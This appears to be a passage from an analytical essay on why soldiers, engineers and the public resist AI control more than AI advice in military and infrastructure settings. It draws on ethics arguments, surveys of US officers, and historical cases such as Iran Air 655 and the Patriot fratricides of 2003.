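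This makes the argument depend on the public attitudes it is supposed to justify. Many people in the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues switched to the autonomous weapon when it made fewer errors, which suggests that the convention is not very firm. Sparrow concedes that his case is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like, though he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that the concept has too many meanings to be the only basis for a ban. One critic she discusses, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, argues that the harm to dignity comes from the dread civilians feel. By that standard, a remotely piloted drone circling over a village could be just as bad.

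The point about mercy holds up best against these replies, but only for some weapons. A soldier at a checkpoint can see that a driver is terrified, or that the person holding a rifle is a child. Replacing that soldier with a machine removes a real chance of mercy, but there is very little chance to lose when an autonomous missile replaces an artillery shell.

An AI adviser meets the literal demand for a human decision, because someone who knows what killing is makes the final choice, but it may not address the reasons behind that demand. The software still reduces people to data points when it ranks them, and Asaro insists that a human decision-maker also needs training, information and time to deliberate. He writes that someone who has to approve a stream of listed targets quickly may be no better than an automaton. If the list effectively determines who dies, the dignity argument applies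 to an AI adviser almost as strongly as to an autonomous weapon.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack (proportionality) and take all feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, including in their choice of weapons (precaution). Critics argue that applying these rules requires an understanding of context that machines lack, so a machine applying them on its own would break them.

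Distinction depends on people's conduct and condition as well as their uniforms. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Asaro describes three tests the International Committee of the Red Cross uses to decide when they do: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be intended to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night could be planting a bomb or repairing a drain. Attackers must also spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and Sparrow points out that an unconscious soldier may look to a sensor much like one lying in ambush.

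Amanda Sharkey reports Noel Sharkey's distinction between easy and hard proportionality problems. Software might manage the easy problem, such as choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth attacking near a school at all. That depends on the target's military value, which changes during a battle.

Some of these claims about machines are out of date. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting interpretations of a case as a court does. Language models now routinely do this with written arguments. But a model that can discuss the Red Cross tests may still be unable to tell from a blurred image what a man beside a road intends.

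Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that machines should be compared with real soldiers and could eventually obey the laws of war better than they do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger and need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. It could also combine information from more and better sensors than a person can, and report violations by the soldiers it operates alongside.

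Arkin cites a 2006 US Surgeon General's report on soldiers and marines in Iraq as evidence of human failings. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily, and 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

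These figures show that human compliance is poor, but they don't show that machines would do better. A robot without anger can still mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle. Arkin admits that reliable target discrimination, the translation of law into software, and the assignment of responsibility were all unsolved problems when he wrote.

Sparrow objects to judging autonomous weapons by whether they do better than human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians cannot excuse himself by saying that others would have killed three, so a machine that does better than the average soldier may still violate what an army owes to civilians. He also does not think that civilians' preference for the machine would justify using it, because people who must choose between robots and badly trained troops in their streets have not freely consented to either. These objections explain why a lower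 death toll does not settle whether an army should use the machine, but they give little help to a commander who must attack with either the machine or soldiers. The duty of precaution then seems to favour whichever will kill fewer civilians. Heyns acknowledges that armies might even be obliged to use autonomous weapons if those complied with the law better than the human alternative.

Whether machines can reliably identify military targets probably depends on the setting. Sparrow accepts that they may be able to in submarine warfare, air combat and strikes on enemy artillery, where few civilians are present and the targets have distinctive signatures. He thinks they will not be able to in cities or counterinsurgency for the foreseeable future. He also thinks that having the machine refer difficult cases to a human would not solve the problem, because a machine that cannot reliably make moral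 judgments cannot reliably identify which cases to refer.

A separate reply is that the law binds the people who use weapons and does not require a human decision for each shot. Filler, like the Pentagon's directive, allows human judgment to come before launch. In his view, a commander who sets a system's targets and limits has delegated only the execution. Asaro argues instead that the law implicitly requires human judgment each time force is used. Filler's reading fits existing weapons better, but it makes the commander's judgment depend on conditions that can change after launch. An order to destroy any artillery that fires from an empty valley in the next ten minutes will probably still be sound when the weapon strikes, but an order to patrol a city for three days could be out of date within the hour. Filler himself says that nobody may lawfully use a system they cannot reliably understand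 in the circumstances, which would rule out many such patrols.

Advisory systems leave the legal duty with a person, and they can help that person by finding a school or hospital that a tired analyst would miss. But if an officer accepts the label "combatant" without any other information, the system is in effect applying the rule of distinction itself. Filler is especially worried about advice on whether to go to war. A confident forecast that an enemy is about to attack may make leaders feel compelled to strike first. If the forecast is wrong, it could start a war, which would do more harm than an autonomous weapon that mistakenly kills everyone in a building.

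### When a grid controller cuts off a hospital

Suppose a storm brings down two transmission lines and an AI controller has seconds to disconnect some customers before the whole grid fails. The controller cuts off a district that includes a hospital. The hospital's backup generator does not start, and a patient on a ventilator dies.

Nobody intended to harm the patient. One way to separate intended harm from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would have failed if the victim had been unhurt. A drone strike on a soldier fails if he walks away, but the grid plan would have worked just as well if the generator had started. The patient is like a civilian killed by a strike on a nearby tank, where the attacker may have foreseen the death but did not seek it. Filler argues that the ethics of such deaths depends on the judgment of the person who authorised the force, since no weapon has ever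 had intentions. By the same reasoning, if the utility's managers knew that the hospital was on that circuit, they should have decided beforehand whether the risk was acceptable.

A learning controller might instead find a switching sequence whose risks nobody had judged, because nobody had considered it. Zoë Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021) addresses harms of this kind. Matthias's argument applies directly here, since it concerned learning machines of every sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise presents the responsibility gap as a problem for complex computer technologies generally. The gap is less of a problem for an ordinary protection relay, which is predictable.

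The gap is probably easier to close in infrastructure than in war. Heyns doubted that civil lawsuits would help victims of autonomous weapons, who would have to sue from abroad, often without the money to do so. A patient's family usually lives in the same country as the utility and can turn to that country's courts and regulators. The family may then get compensation and an explanation even if no individual is to blame.

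The objection that people have not consented to the risk also applies to AI control of infrastructure, but less strongly than to military AI. Electricity customers rarely agree to a particular method of control, and a patient on a ventilator cannot choose another grid. But the people at risk also benefit from the service, and in a democracy they have some influence over its regulation. Civilians in a war zone may have no say over the army whose weapons endanger them, and may gain nothing from its success.

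The distribution of harm matters in both sectors. Heyns warned that autonomous weapons would shift the risks of war from the side that uses them to the soldiers and civilians on the other side. A grid controller could also distribute harm unfairly, even with no enemy involved. If it minimised the economic cost of blackouts, it might repeatedly cut off the same poor district because an hour without power costs less there. Simpson and Müller's question about a fair distribution of risk fits this case better than Sparrow's question about who is responsible for each death.

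The argument about dignity in targeting does not apply to infrastructure, because the controller has not singled out the patient to die. The rules of distinction and proportionality do not apply either, since they govern attacks. Heyns drew a similar line in 2013, noting that robots already affected life and death in surgery and disaster rescue but did not decide to kill. He later made a broader dignity argument that does apply to infrastructure. In a 2017 paper quoted by Sharkey, he called for meaningful human control of AI in general, arguing that replacing human decisions undermines what makes life valuable. That concern is strongest when software must choose between people, for example by deciding which homes with medical equipment keep their power. Engineers and regulators can reduce the concern by setting the priorities in advance, much as a commander sets limits for a weapon.

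If these arguments reflect why people object, moving from advice to control should add more opposition in defence than in infrastructure, because only military control lets a machine choose to kill someone. Opposition to AI control of the grid should depend more on reliability, liability and fairness, and should fall as evidence on these improves. It should rise when the AI has to ration a service between people. A gun that shoots down missiles should attract less opposition than a drone that hunts soldiers. The nine-country survey's larger drop in support for lethal systems fits this pattern, although the survey covered only military uses. If people resisted an AI that disconnects districts as much as one that shoots soldiers, that would suggest that concern for dignity explains little of their opposition.

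## Professional and organisational reasons to keep the final decision

Soldiers and engineers may resist giving AI control even if they have no moral objection to it, because it changes their jobs. Their rank or licence authorises them to make certain decisions and makes them answerable for the results. They keep those decisions when software only advises them, but when it acts on its own they lose some of them and may still be answerable for what happens.

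### Duties that belong to a person

Military authority depends on orders that one person gives and another must obey. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Paul Lushenko, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, Sparrow imagines a soldier at a checkpoint who says he is there because a computer told him to be. Sparrow expects the army to lose the goodwill of an occupied population if soldiers give this answer. Taking orders from a computer would also complicate the army's own discipline, because a court that punishes an unlawful order needs to identify the officer who gave it. An officer who posts the soldier on a program's recommendation has still given the order, but if the program posts him directly, investigators have to find whoever put it in charge.

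Civilian regulation also assigns duties to people. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that this rule has stood for decades and courts have consistently upheld it, although the autopilot now controls the aircraft for far more of a typical flight than the pilot does. Conventional American reactors need individually licensed operators, and North American grid control rooms need certified ones. An operator who enters a setting suggested by a program is still doing the licensed work, but if the program enters a wrong setting itself, the regulator has nobody's licence to suspend.

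Insurers probably have a similar interest in keeping a person responsible, because they can compare an operator's conduct with the written procedure and decide whether it was negligent. If an accident happens while AI is in control, they may have to divide the fault among the software's supplier, the company that adjusted it and the manager who switched it on. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions a clear chain of responsibility as a traditional reason for keeping a human at the point where force is used. But it also gives reasons to doubt that this person can reliably correct the machine in a fast-moving fight, since the person has the same limited information as the machine and far less capacity to process it.

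Advice can still affect an operator's liability, because it leaves a record. After a blackout, a lawyer can ask why the operator ignored a recommendation that would have prevented it, or why she followed bad advice without checking it. She keeps her authority, but disagreeing is riskier when the adviser is usually right.

New American reactor rules show how a regulator can make safety depend less on individually licensed people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a final rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, in March 2026. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident may use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. A proposed rule for very small reactors, Part 57, makes a similar distinction, according to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*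 by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The proposal would also allow remote and autonomous operation, though the NRC asked for comments on whether this needs extra safeguards. Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order on NRC reform.

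The NRC therefore relaxes its requirement for a personal licence only where safety does not depend on a person. To qualify, a company has to show beforehand that the reactor stays safe without its operator. This is easier to show for a small reactor with little fuel and passive safety features than for a large plant run by a model that learned its behaviour from data.

### Careers and professional territory

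The political scientist Stephen Rosen, who studied military innovation in the 1980s and 1990s, argued that armed forces adopt a new way of fighting in peacetime when senior officers create a path to promotion for the juniors who practise it. Change is slow because those juniors take many years to reach high rank. Until then, promotion boards consist largely of people who rose through the older specialities. On this account, an artillery officer has good reason to welcome software that finds targets, because it makes her better at the work that earns promotion, but a system that also chooses the targets and fires makes that work less valuable. Pilots' attitudes to unmanned aircraft are the usual example.

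In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described how occupations compete for the right to control particular kinds of work. He regarded advising on another profession's work as a weaker claim than doing it, but one that could lead to a takeover. Abbott was writing about rival groups of people, such as doctors and psychologists. If his theory also applies to AI, professionals should be wary of some advisory tools too. A grid controller whose software recommends every switching plan might reasonably worry that the company will eventually stop paying someone to accept them.

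### What American officers trust and support

Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The US military draws future generals and admirals from these students, so they will help decide how it uses AI.

One was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions that combine features at random, so that a researcher can estimate each feature's effect. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) explains that nearly 100 officers each rated nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major rival, giving more than 800 ratings. The descriptions varied the technology's platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and of soldiers saved, its contribution to the mission, its regulation, and which other country had adopted it. Officers rated their trust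 from 1 to 5, which Lushenko (2026) converted to a 0-to-1 scale in *AI, trust, and the war room*.

| Change in the description | Average change in trust (0–1 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Some human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
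| Fewest civilian deaths (0–2) to most | −0.31 |

Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust by about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. They also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with a person, so more human control did not always increase trust. The number of civilian deaths affected their trust more than three times as much as autonomy did. In this respect the officers resembled the members of the public who changed their minds about autonomous drones when they learned the error rates.

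Some of the results suggest that officers are concerned about accountability. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Lushenko suggests that broad regulation may appeal to officers partly because it spreads responsibility for civilian deaths. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, and he thinks such approval may help shield commanders from blame. But that association was statistically weak, and respect for the law would also explain the answers.

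The experiment behind Lushenko's 2026 results can't show whether officers would trust AI more as an adviser to generals than as a weapon. Its scenario described a technology that the US Army used in a war, and his 2024 article described the experiment as a study of trust on the battlefield. He nevertheless presents the 2026 results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions.

His other experiment, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), varied the level of decision directly. Officers read one of four versions of a scenario, in which AI made or aided either tactical or strategic decisions under either human or machine oversight, or a baseline version that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Trust in strategic AI was 18.8 percent below the baseline under machine oversight and still 10.5 percent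 below it under human oversight.

Tactical AI under machine oversight received the most support, about 6.5 percent above the baseline, even though this version gave humans the least control over the fighting. Officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks this is because they feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. In the podcast, he says senior officers have been "enculturated" to support such systems because military leaders present them as necessary for keeping an advantage over an adversary. Alternatively, the officers may have reasonably decided that fighting without a weapon they doubted would be worse than fighting with it.

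The officers were thus most supportive of machine control in tactical fighting, which their subordinates would mostly direct, and least supportive of it in strategy, the work they were preparing for. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could sound judgement, if machines are better at finding targets than at deciding what a war is for. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

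A follow-up survey of nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities in November 2023 fits Rosen's theory a little better. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. They had no established speciality to protect, but they also had little experience of answering for a mistaken strike, which may explain their tolerance for error equally well.

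### Blame without control

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor. The operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started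 the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A presidential commission recognised systemic problems but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official finding is likely to be pilot error, even if years of monitoring an automatic system have left that pilot out of practice.

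Operators who know this history have reason to resist nominal supervision as well as full delegation. At level 4 on the ten-step scale, where the machine only suggests a plan, a controller has the authority to decide and is responsible for the result. At level 10 she has neither authority nor responsibility, and may have lost her job. At levels 6 and 7 she may keep the responsibility but lose most of the authority, because she has only a few seconds to veto an action or learns of it afterwards. Someone who refuses to supervise such a system may be refusing liability for decisions she can't realistically check. She might accept the post if she had more time to intervene, the power to switch the system off, or an employer that accepted liability for its errors.

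Elish's most recent case involves this kind of post. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off in autonomous mode. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but the driver might face charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. She had been looking down shortly before the crash, so the blame had some basis, but it fell much more heavily on her than on the system's designers.

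The nearest human does not always take the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had months to trace the fault before the accidents became public, and newspapers blamed the computer. Survey experiments by Zwald and colleagues also seem to conflict with her argument, because American respondents blamed a drone's operator less as the drone's autonomy increased. However, they knew how much control the operator had, and people who see a video of a distracted driver may not. Elish's argument rests on a few prominent accidents, so it shows that operators can become scapegoats but not how often they do. Even a small chance of becoming a scapegoat might lead a controller to resist AI control if the blame would end her career.

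### What organisations gain from delegation

Employers sometimes benefit from keeping a human in a nominal role. According to an article in War on the Rocks, if lawyers and compliance officers define trust in military AI, the Pentagon will probably spend more on making sure someone can be blamed and less on helping troops. A manager who wants someone to blame could publicly insist on human control while giving the human very little of it.

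Organisations also have strong reasons to remove people from decisions altogether. A company can save on staff if one remote crew monitors several small reactors, and NRC staff expected developers to propose new staffing arrangements and more autonomous operation. Existing rules may not hinder AI much elsewhere in the industry. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that an NRC review found current regulations flexible enough to cover many new uses.

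Keeping their own people out of danger gives armed forces another incentive to delegate to AI. Lushenko quotes Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, imagining soldiers who sip coffee in offices while an AI system manages robotic weapons. Delegation can also centralise authority. A general who directly gives a drone force its targets and limits depends less on the judgment of colonels and captains, and so may gain control over the battle at their expense. The middle ranks are likely to resist only weakly if the people who benefit also write their orders and decide their promotions.

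Some professional resistance is probably self-interested. Rail unions face this suspicion when they oppose driverless trains, and an officer who says that only a human can command a squadron may be worried about their own career. But people with a stake in the existing system may also know best how its replacement fails. One way to separate the motives is to see what changes their minds. Guaranteed jobs should soften opposition based on fear of redundancy, and an employer's promise to accept liability should soften opposition based on fear of blame. Neither should do much to reassure an operator who thinks the machine is unsafe.

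These incentives may make the gap between resistance to AI advice and resistance to AI control more similar across the two sectors than we would expect from the moral arguments. Running a power grid doesn't involve killing an enemy, but a grid controller can lose a certificate, a job or a lawsuit over a machine's decision. Infrastructure workers may also find it easier than soldiers to act on their objections. In the United States they can often join a union and bargain over staffing, while soldiers can't unionise and must obey a lawful order to use a system they distrust.

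## Military automation before modern AI

Armed forces gave machines some authority over weapons long before modern AI, so their history can show which objections stopped or slowed delegation. The best-documented cases are American, partly because the US military has published inquiries into its worst accidents.

### SAGE

In the 1950s, the US Air Force feared that Soviet bombers would arrive before its controllers could work out their course. The narrator of an Air Force film warned that by then "it would be too late to act" (Computer History Museum, video transcript, 2017). A scientific committee led by George Valley recommended sending radar data automatically to a central computer. The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. According to MITRE, a research organisation that grew out of the project, the full network had hundreds of radars and 24 direction centres.

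SAGE's computers turned the radar reports into tracks of individual aircraft. Operators picked out aircraft on a screen with a light gun and gave them identification numbers (Computer History Museum, *A SAGE Defense*). According to Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the system highlighted the defences within range of each target, and an operator then ordered one of them to engage. SAGE therefore gathered and analysed information automatically and narrowed the choice of defences, but a person still decided whether to attack. Later it could send updates directly to the intercepting forces, which automated part of the interception too.

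SAGE's computers took over calculations that people could not do fast enough, while officers went on giving the orders. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, mentions no dispute over this arrangement. It lasted for as long as SAGE mattered, but that is a weak test of whether people would keep the decision to engage. By the time the network was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had changed from bombers to missiles, which left much less time to decide.

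The Army gave its computers far more authority for missile defence. In the 1970s, the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, an anti-missile system that John Hawley describes as near-autonomous in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Once a person gave permission to begin, the computer ran the battle. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, thinks this was reasonable for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space.

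### Automatic defence of ships

The Navy was also short of time. Work traces the military's interest in automating air defence to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945. In 1956 the Navy began developing a smaller version of SAGE for groups of ships. The later Aegis system combines radars, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that its designers wanted to protect aircraft carriers from large raids by Soviet anti-ship missiles.

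A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre about every three seconds. If a ship detects one 20 kilometres away, the crew has about a minute to identify it, choose a weapon and fire, and several missiles may arrive together. According to the Navy's engineering command, NAVSEA, Aegis operators normally select the weapon, and the computer calculates when to fire and where to intercept. Aegis also has an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm its operators. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used as a ship's last defence, can also find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself. The crew can override both systems.

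Few people seem to have objected to these automatic modes. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) calls rapid defence against missiles a generally accepted necessity. He treats it as teamwork between people and machines rather than as the use of autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon's directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. Under either label, the moral objections are weak, because an incoming missile has nobody aboard and a crew that insisted on approving every shot could die before it finished.

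Crews have still been careful about when they let these weapons fire. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that on the day the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, one of its Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

### Iran Air Flight 655

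On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Only he and his tactical action officer had the authority to release weapons.

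The Aegis data were accurate. The Airbus was climbing within a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. An operator selected it as it took off but left his identification equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds afterwards. The equipment picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter.

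Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but let the aircraft come closer, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Another sailor then reported repeatedly that it was descending towards the ship, although his console showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed these reports on without checking his own console. Rogers fired when the aircraft came within 10 miles.

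The investigators consulted medical experts, who suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since there had been intelligence warnings of trouble around the 4 July holiday and an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

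The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have changed the decision, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude.

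The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first publicly repeated the crew's mistake, saying that the plane had been diving. Navy leaders had feared that the disaster would discredit Aegis, but Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the crew got the blame. The crew members were not punished. Officials found that none of them had been negligent, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight.

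The investigators recommended no change to the rules of engagement. They proposed displaying altitude on the ship's large screens, making the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft, and training crews to pick out threats among civilian flights. Crist decided to correct an instruction to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Defence secretary Frank Carlucci announced new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

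Human approval therefore did not prevent the disaster. Work argues that more automation might have prevented it by helping the crew combine and process the data. This is plausible for the altitude error. But Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. A fully automatic system following the crew's rules might also have attacked an aircraft that came from a military airfield and did not answer.

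### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot air-defence system failed in the opposite way, because it misidentified aircraft and its crews believed the identifications. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The same weapon can therefore be used for either advice or control.

Specialists opposed the automatic mode from the beginning. In studies before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found the mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there was far more it could misidentify. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use this mode.

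That limit lasted only until the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then reduced the experience and training of its crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

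During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a radar-seeking missile, and a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the two shootdowns were among only 11 engagements by American Patriot units.

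After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so one battery fired immediately. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

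An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The case resembles the ones Elish describes, in which an operator takes the blame for a badly designed system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, identified wider causes. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and Patriot batteries had little contact with the rest of the air defences. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war in which crews engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

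With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms. If it detected all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about 13 alarms, four of them false. A crew that fired on every alarm would be firing at its own side nearly a third of the time.

Hawley's 2007 report describes an organisation that had taught its Patriot crews in a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's board considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

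The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but the Air Force, which directs Patriot units in combat, had already gone further. After the second shootdown, it withdrew the units' authority to fire even in self-defence, so every launch needed its specific approval. Hawley notes that there is often no time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm only because no more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

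The Army also revised the software and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But similar errors appeared in a major test of the new software about three years after the war. About a decade after the war, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, still considered the training inadequate for complex engagements.

After the Vincennes disaster, captains kept the power to fire and the Navy tried to give them clearer information, but after the Patriot shootdowns, crews lost the power to let the machine fire. Institutions may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. The difference may also reflect who was killed, since the Vincennes killed foreign civilians, while Patriot killed British and American aircrew and the service that restricted it had its own pilots to protect.

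### Aircraft without a pilot aboard

The US Air Force's reluctance about unmanned aircraft had little to do with handing decisions to machines. A pilot on the ground flew the Predator drones of the 2000s, and a person decided when to fire their missiles. Yet the Air Force was slow to provide as many drones as commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted. In April 2008, Defence Secretary Robert Gates told officers at the Air War College that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of working. He set up a task force that month to speed up deliveries.

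According to Deveraux, a 25-year Pentagon plan from 2005 had already recommended unmanned aircraft for missions that were dull, dirty or dangerous. A dull mission might be flying a set route for hours to collect electronic signals, while a dangerous one might cross heavily defended airspace. The plan's main aim was to gather intelligence and relieve a limited number of troops, not to let machines choose targets. A second plan in 2007 covered all kinds of unmanned systems and predicted that the armed forces would use more and more of them.

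Despite Gates's complaint, Air Force leaders could reasonably worry that slow drones would not survive against modern air defences. But their reluctance also fits Rosen's theory about military careers, because a drone removes the pilot from the cockpit even when a person still controls the weapon. The wars made their reluctance hard to defend, since troops on the ground needed the surveillance immediately and the enemy could rarely shoot a drone down. Professional resistance delayed the adoption of drones but did not produce a lasting limit on them.

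### Taking the controls from F-16 pilots

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control from a pilot who is still in the aircraft. It is meant to prevent crashes in which, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues explain, a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. The pilot may, for example, be disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn.

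Engineers first tried giving pilots advice, fitting six different warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Unconscious pilots could not respond, and conscious pilots often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they were annoying and came too early. The team behind the automatic system concluded that it had to be able to take control and be "nuisance free". Lyons and colleagues, who studied what led people to trust the system, use the term "nuisance budget".

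Taking control made it easier for the system to avoid interrupting pilots unnecessarily. A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to understand it and react, so it often sounds when the pilot has already seen the mountain. A computer reacts almost instantly, so it can wait until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and climbs. The rest of the time it runs in the background, and the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

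Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. Engineers then adjusted it to protect pilots in more situations and interfere with them less, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and more than 600 had it by 2016. By about 2020, it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. This count of successes does not show how much the overall crash rate fell.

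Cost savings also helped the system gain acceptance. One analysis for the Air Force estimated that each dollar spent on it would save $65 in replacement aircraft. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says that cost savings ultimately persuaded people to adopt the technology. In the same note, which considers the system for airliners, NLR also says that pilots are adamant about keeping final authority.

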